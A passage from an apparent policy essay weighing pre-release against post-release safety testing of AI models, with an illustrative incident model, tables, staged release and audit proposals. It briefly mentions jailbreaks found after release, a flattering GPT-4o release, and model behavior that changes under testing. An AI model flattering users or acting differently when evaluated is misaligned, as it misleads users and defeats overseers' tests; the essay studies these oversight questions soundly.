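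Governments and developers could fix some of this. Narayanan and Kapoor support legal protection for researchers and transparency requirements for developers, and the EU Code requires its signatories to give some evaluators free access after release. These measures would probably bring in more and better testers. However, a developer that selects evaluators and gives them a version with fewer safeguards is providing privileged access rather than relying on the public, and it could often have provided the same access before release.

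### Who finds the fault first?

Kapoor and Narayanan point out that someone who jailbreaks a model still needs materials, specialized equipment and practical skill to carry out a biological attack. Acquiring these takes time and gives others a chance to notice, especially if suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA. Testers might therefore find a fault in the model's safeguards long before anyone could exploit it to cause mass harm.

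A cyberattack can be much faster. Attackers get a public model on the same day as testers, and they have no reason to report what they find. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers do not have to wait while organizations slowly adopt new technology. They recall that in the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

They reply that defenders can use the same tools. Programs that search automatically for software flaws have outperformed people for years, and they became a core part of defense even though anyone could download them. That is good evidence that defenders can benefit in the long run. But the same essay lists schools, hospitals and power grids among the systems that are still poorly defended, and a hospital cannot repair all its software in the week after a model comes out. For cyberattacks, the premise is weakest just after release,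 when testers are starting work.

There is little direct evidence on whether testers or criminals find a model's weaknesses first. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor described a "striking dearth of knowledge regarding how threat actors actually use AI." Developers have better information in their logs, but outsiders cannot check it. Testing would also miss some misuse, whether done before or after release. If a criminal splits a fraud into separate innocent tasks for a model, the developer may mean to allow every answer.

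### Can the developer still fix it?

Developers can correct hosted models, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o and Anthropic did with Fable 5, and can make more repairs if the first is too narrow. But they cannot correct copies of a model's weights that people have already downloaded.

Kapoor and Narayanan would answer that losing control of the weights matters less than it seems, because they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. If a dangerous ability will soon be widespread anyway, spending on defenses does more good than trying to contain one model.

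This is a reason to worry less about correction, but it does not make correction possible. A few months' warning could also be valuable. If testers discover before release that a model can attack a common kind of software, companies can start repairing that software before attackers have the model. Tests after release cannot provide this head start, which Kapoor and Narayanan themselves see as the benefit of early evaluation.

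### Does the prospect of exposure keep developers honest?

A company that makes a false safety claim may lose customers when outsiders expose it. Narayanan and Kapoor find support for this in self-driving cars, where Waymo led in safety while two less careful competitors, Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit, failed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a similar pressure among AI companies. He asks job candidates who choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

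The car example also shows the limits of reputation. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, Cruise fell behind partly because a regulator took away its license, so damage to its reputation was not the only cause. They contrast cars with social media, where harm is hard to trace to a product and market pressure has arguably failed to make companies safer. Misuse of a language model is probably closer to social media, because a hospital hit by a cyberattack will rarely learn which model the attacker used, let alone which claim in its system card was wrong.

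Another limit is that testing after release can expose a false safety claim only if the claim is precise enough to test. OpenAI never said what score would have put o3 over its High threshold, so no outside test could prove the company wrong about whether o3 crossed it. A developer that fears embarrassment can make its claims vaguer, and California's SB 53 does little to prevent this.

Amodei's main objection is that reputation would have to restrain every company. He writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" because a single careless developer could put the public at risk (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

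### An illustrative model

The number of misuse incidents a fault causes after release depends on how quickly outsiders find it, how quickly the developer fixes it and how the model was released. As a hypothetical example, suppose attackers exploit a fault in a newly released hosted model's safeguards, causing 0.5 misuse incidents a day until the developer fixes it. If outsiders take 3 days to find the fault and the developer takes 10 more to fix it, there will be 13 × 0.5 = 6.5 incidents.

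Now suppose that, before release, testers find 60% of such faults and the developer fixes them. The other 40% still cause 6.5 incidents each, so the average per fault falls to 0.4 × 6.5 = 2.6. If the developer instead releases weights that nobody can recall, the fault causes about 180 incidents in the first year. The table varies these assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption | Incidents without early testing | Incidents if early testers catch 60% of faults |
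|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, 3 days to find the fault and 10 to fix it | 6.5 | 2.6 |
| Developer suspends the model as soon as someone finds the fault | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Outsiders take 60 days to find the fault | 35 | 14 |
| The finder publishes the method, and misuse rises tenfold until the fix | 51.5 | 20.6 |
| Faults that early testers miss take 30 days to find | 11.9 | 8.0 |
| Weights that nobody can recall, first year | About 180 | About 73 |

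Doubling the daily rate of misuse would double the number of incidents under every option but would not change the percentage that early testing prevents. The speed of discovery affects the ranking of the options more. If a flaw were found quickly and the model suspended immediately, a developer that did no early testing would have fewer incidents than one that tested early but left the model running during repairs. But the suspension would also take the model away from every legitimate user.

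Early testing helps less if the faults it misses are also hard for outsiders to find. When those faults take 30 days to find, early testers still catch 60% of all faults but prevent only a third of the incidents. This case seems more realistic than the first row, since experts tend to find the easy faults first both before and after a release.

These averages count all incidents equally. Suppose one incident in 1,000 is a catastrophe. For a hosted model, each fault then has about a 0.65% chance of leading to at least one catastrophe without early testing, and 0.26% with it. For public weights, the chances over a year are about 17% and 7%. A faster repair would lower the figures for the hosted model, but even an immediate suspension would leave the 0.15% chance of a catastrophe in the first three days, which only action before release can reduce.

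Early testing also has a drawback if it delays a useful model. Suppose testing takes 28 days, roughly the 20 business days in the EU Code's example, and the release waits for it. In the first row, early testing prevents 3.9 incidents per fault. With one such fault per model, the delay is worthwhile only if a day's use of the model is worth less than preventing about 0.14 incidents. For public weights, early testing prevents about 110 incidents in the first year, so the delay is worthwhile if a day's use is worth less than preventing about four.

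Catastrophes change this calculation too. If one incident in 1,000 does as much damage as 100,000 ordinary ones, the break-even point for the hosted model rises from 0.14 to about 14 ordinary incidents a day.

*Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Altman's argument that AI's benefits justify accepting some harm. In the model, that view is most persuasive for a hosted system whose faults are mild and easy to find. It is much less persuasive when nobody can recall the weights or when a single incident could be a disaster. Delay may also do less harm than in this example, because testers can often work while the developer prepares the launch in other ways. It may do more harm if defenders would have used the AI model to repair their own systems.

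### Where testing after release is enough

The answer therefore depends on the claim and the form of release. In the table below, "replaces" means that testing after release can usually give as good an answer as access before it, soon enough to act on. "Partly replaces" means that it can do only part of this. For example, it may refute a false claim in time but not confirm a true one.

| Safety claim | App or API only | API first, weights later | Weights at once |
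|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary skills, or a comparison of them between public models | Replaces | Replaces | Replaces |
| Lack of a dangerous ability | Partly replaces | Partly replaces | Does not replace |
| Safeguards against minor misuse | Replaces | Partly replaces | Partly replaces |
| Safeguards against severe misuse | Partly replaces | Partly replaces | Does not replace |
| Behavior that is common in everyday use | Replaces | Replaces | Partly replaces |
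| Rare behavior, or behavior that changes under testing | Does not replace | Partly replaces | Partly replaces |
| Risks and conduct inside the company | Does not replace | Does not replace | Does not replace |

Releasing weights lets outsiders test a model more deeply, because they can study its internals and remove its refusals. But if they find a dangerous ability, everyone who downloaded the weights already has it.

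For severe misuse of a hosted model, the answer "partly" is a matter of judgment. Outsiders have found serious jailbreaks after release, and developers have patched some of them. Someone who thinks catastrophic misuse is very unlikely could reasonably accept relying on testing after release, but a person who thinks a single failure could kill many people would want testing beforehand, even if it found only a minority of the faults.

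### Releasing in stages

A staged release gives some users access before others, so at least some attackers start later than the first testers. OpenAI had a strong reason to be careful with GPT-6 Astra because it determined before release that the model met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first model to do so. With the right tools and access, such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's policy then required stronger safeguards.

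In the illustrative model, suppose vetted users cause misuse at a tenth of the public rate. If they find the fault in 3 days and the developer fixes it in 10 more, there will be 0.65 incidents instead of 6.5. But if the limited stage ends after 10 days and nobody has found the fault, there will be 7 incidents, 0.5 during that stage and 6.5 afterward. A staged release needs users who try to break the model, or a stage long enough for faults to appear in normal work. OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite a trial with a small group of users.

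Developers of open-weight models can offer an API before releasing the weights. Under the illustrative model, the 11 days between Moonshot's two releases of Kimi K3 would have been enough for testers to find the fault but not for the company to fix it. Waiting 13 days would cut the first year's incidents from about 180 to 6.5, provided that the fix was in the weights themselves, rather than in a new filter on Moonshot's servers, and that attackers could not undo it.

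An API also does not let testers do everything that attackers will do with the weights. OpenAI acknowledges this in its statement on safety, recommending that before a model's weights are shared widely, developers consider how a malicious user could modify it, including by further training. A developer could therefore give selected testers the weights in a secure facility while the public uses the API. Delaying the weights' release would achieve little, though, unless the developer was willing to keep them private if the results were bad.

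### Access that continues

Most early testing ends when the model comes out, but some outsiders now have ongoing access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The pilot includes a secure workplace on site, discussions with employees, a process for settling disputes, and rules on publication and conflicts of interest. Amodei writes that Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, who get access similar to an employee's.

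These arrangements address the biggest gap in testing after release by letting evaluators examine what happens inside the company. The evaluators can also follow a model through later changes. But the company still chooses whom to admit and can end a voluntary pilot, so independent tests of the public model remain useful as a check on the evaluators. If the evaluators report that a safeguard works and an outside tester soon breaks it, readers will have reason to ask how the evaluators tested it.

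Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. They recommend Level 1, which corresponds to the best current practice, as a baseline for all frontier developers. They want the leading companies to reach Level 2 soon. At that level, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. At Level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organizationally feasible.

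Brundage and colleagues define auditing as work based on deep access to non-public information, so testing with an ordinary account would not count as an audit on this scale. They also want findings to expire when the conditions behind them change. Their proposal combines occasional deep assessments with reviews after major events and constant automated checks, including of how the API behaves. Public testers could supply some of those checks. If they found a new jailbreak, for instance, auditors could reopen a finding about safeguards.

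### Making early access a legal duty

Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The state was only considering such bills when Bommasani and colleagues published their report in June 2025. The requirement goes further than the laws in California and New York, which don't require an outsider to check a developer's report.

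An annual audit is well suited to checking claims about a company's practices, such as that staff follow its rules for internal use, but it comes too rarely to replace testing before each release. Anthropic released Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 within five months in 2026, so an annual audit could have missed all three launches. Audits would help most if they examined how the company decides to release a model and whether its earlier decisions followed its own rules.

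Amodei's proposal of November 2026 would regulate individual models more directly. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. They would also have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, would have to test frontier models for biological, cybersecurity, loss-of-control and other risks. Evaluators with roughly the access of an employee would work inside every frontier company.

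The government could block a model's release if the risk to the public was unacceptable, and could also block its training or internal use. These powers would address harm inside the company and weights that nobody can recall, two problems that testing after release cannot solve. Amodei wants such decisions to follow a defined administrative process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls." His concern resembles Anthropic's complaint about the June order against Fable 5, when officials had no such process to follow.

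The proposal would also limit how quickly companies can use AI to build better AI. A model much stronger than its predecessors could not help develop the next one for a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Evaluators could test it during that time, before the company relied on it for research. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. The company also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Its competitors do not have to wait, and Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

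Anthropic has a commercial interest in these rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responded to Amodei's earlier essay on the subject by asking whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The November proposal answers part of this criticism by giving the decisions to government. But a leading company may still be able to afford the required tests more easily than a smaller rival, so lawmakers would have to consider who pays for them and which companies the rules cover.

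Kapoor and Narayanan's objection to licensing would also apply. They argue that a government able to block releases may demand more control as models improve, so supporters should state in advance where they would stop. Amodei's administrative process would limit how officials make decisions, but it would not settle how much risk is unacceptable. Narrower rules could require that models be tested before release and the results published. They could let the government block a release only if the model has open weights or abilities that could cause a catastrophe, since discovering a problem late would do the most harm in those cases.

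Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have said they will make AI regulation a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum standard and leave states free to go further in most areas, which would probably let Illinois keep its audits.
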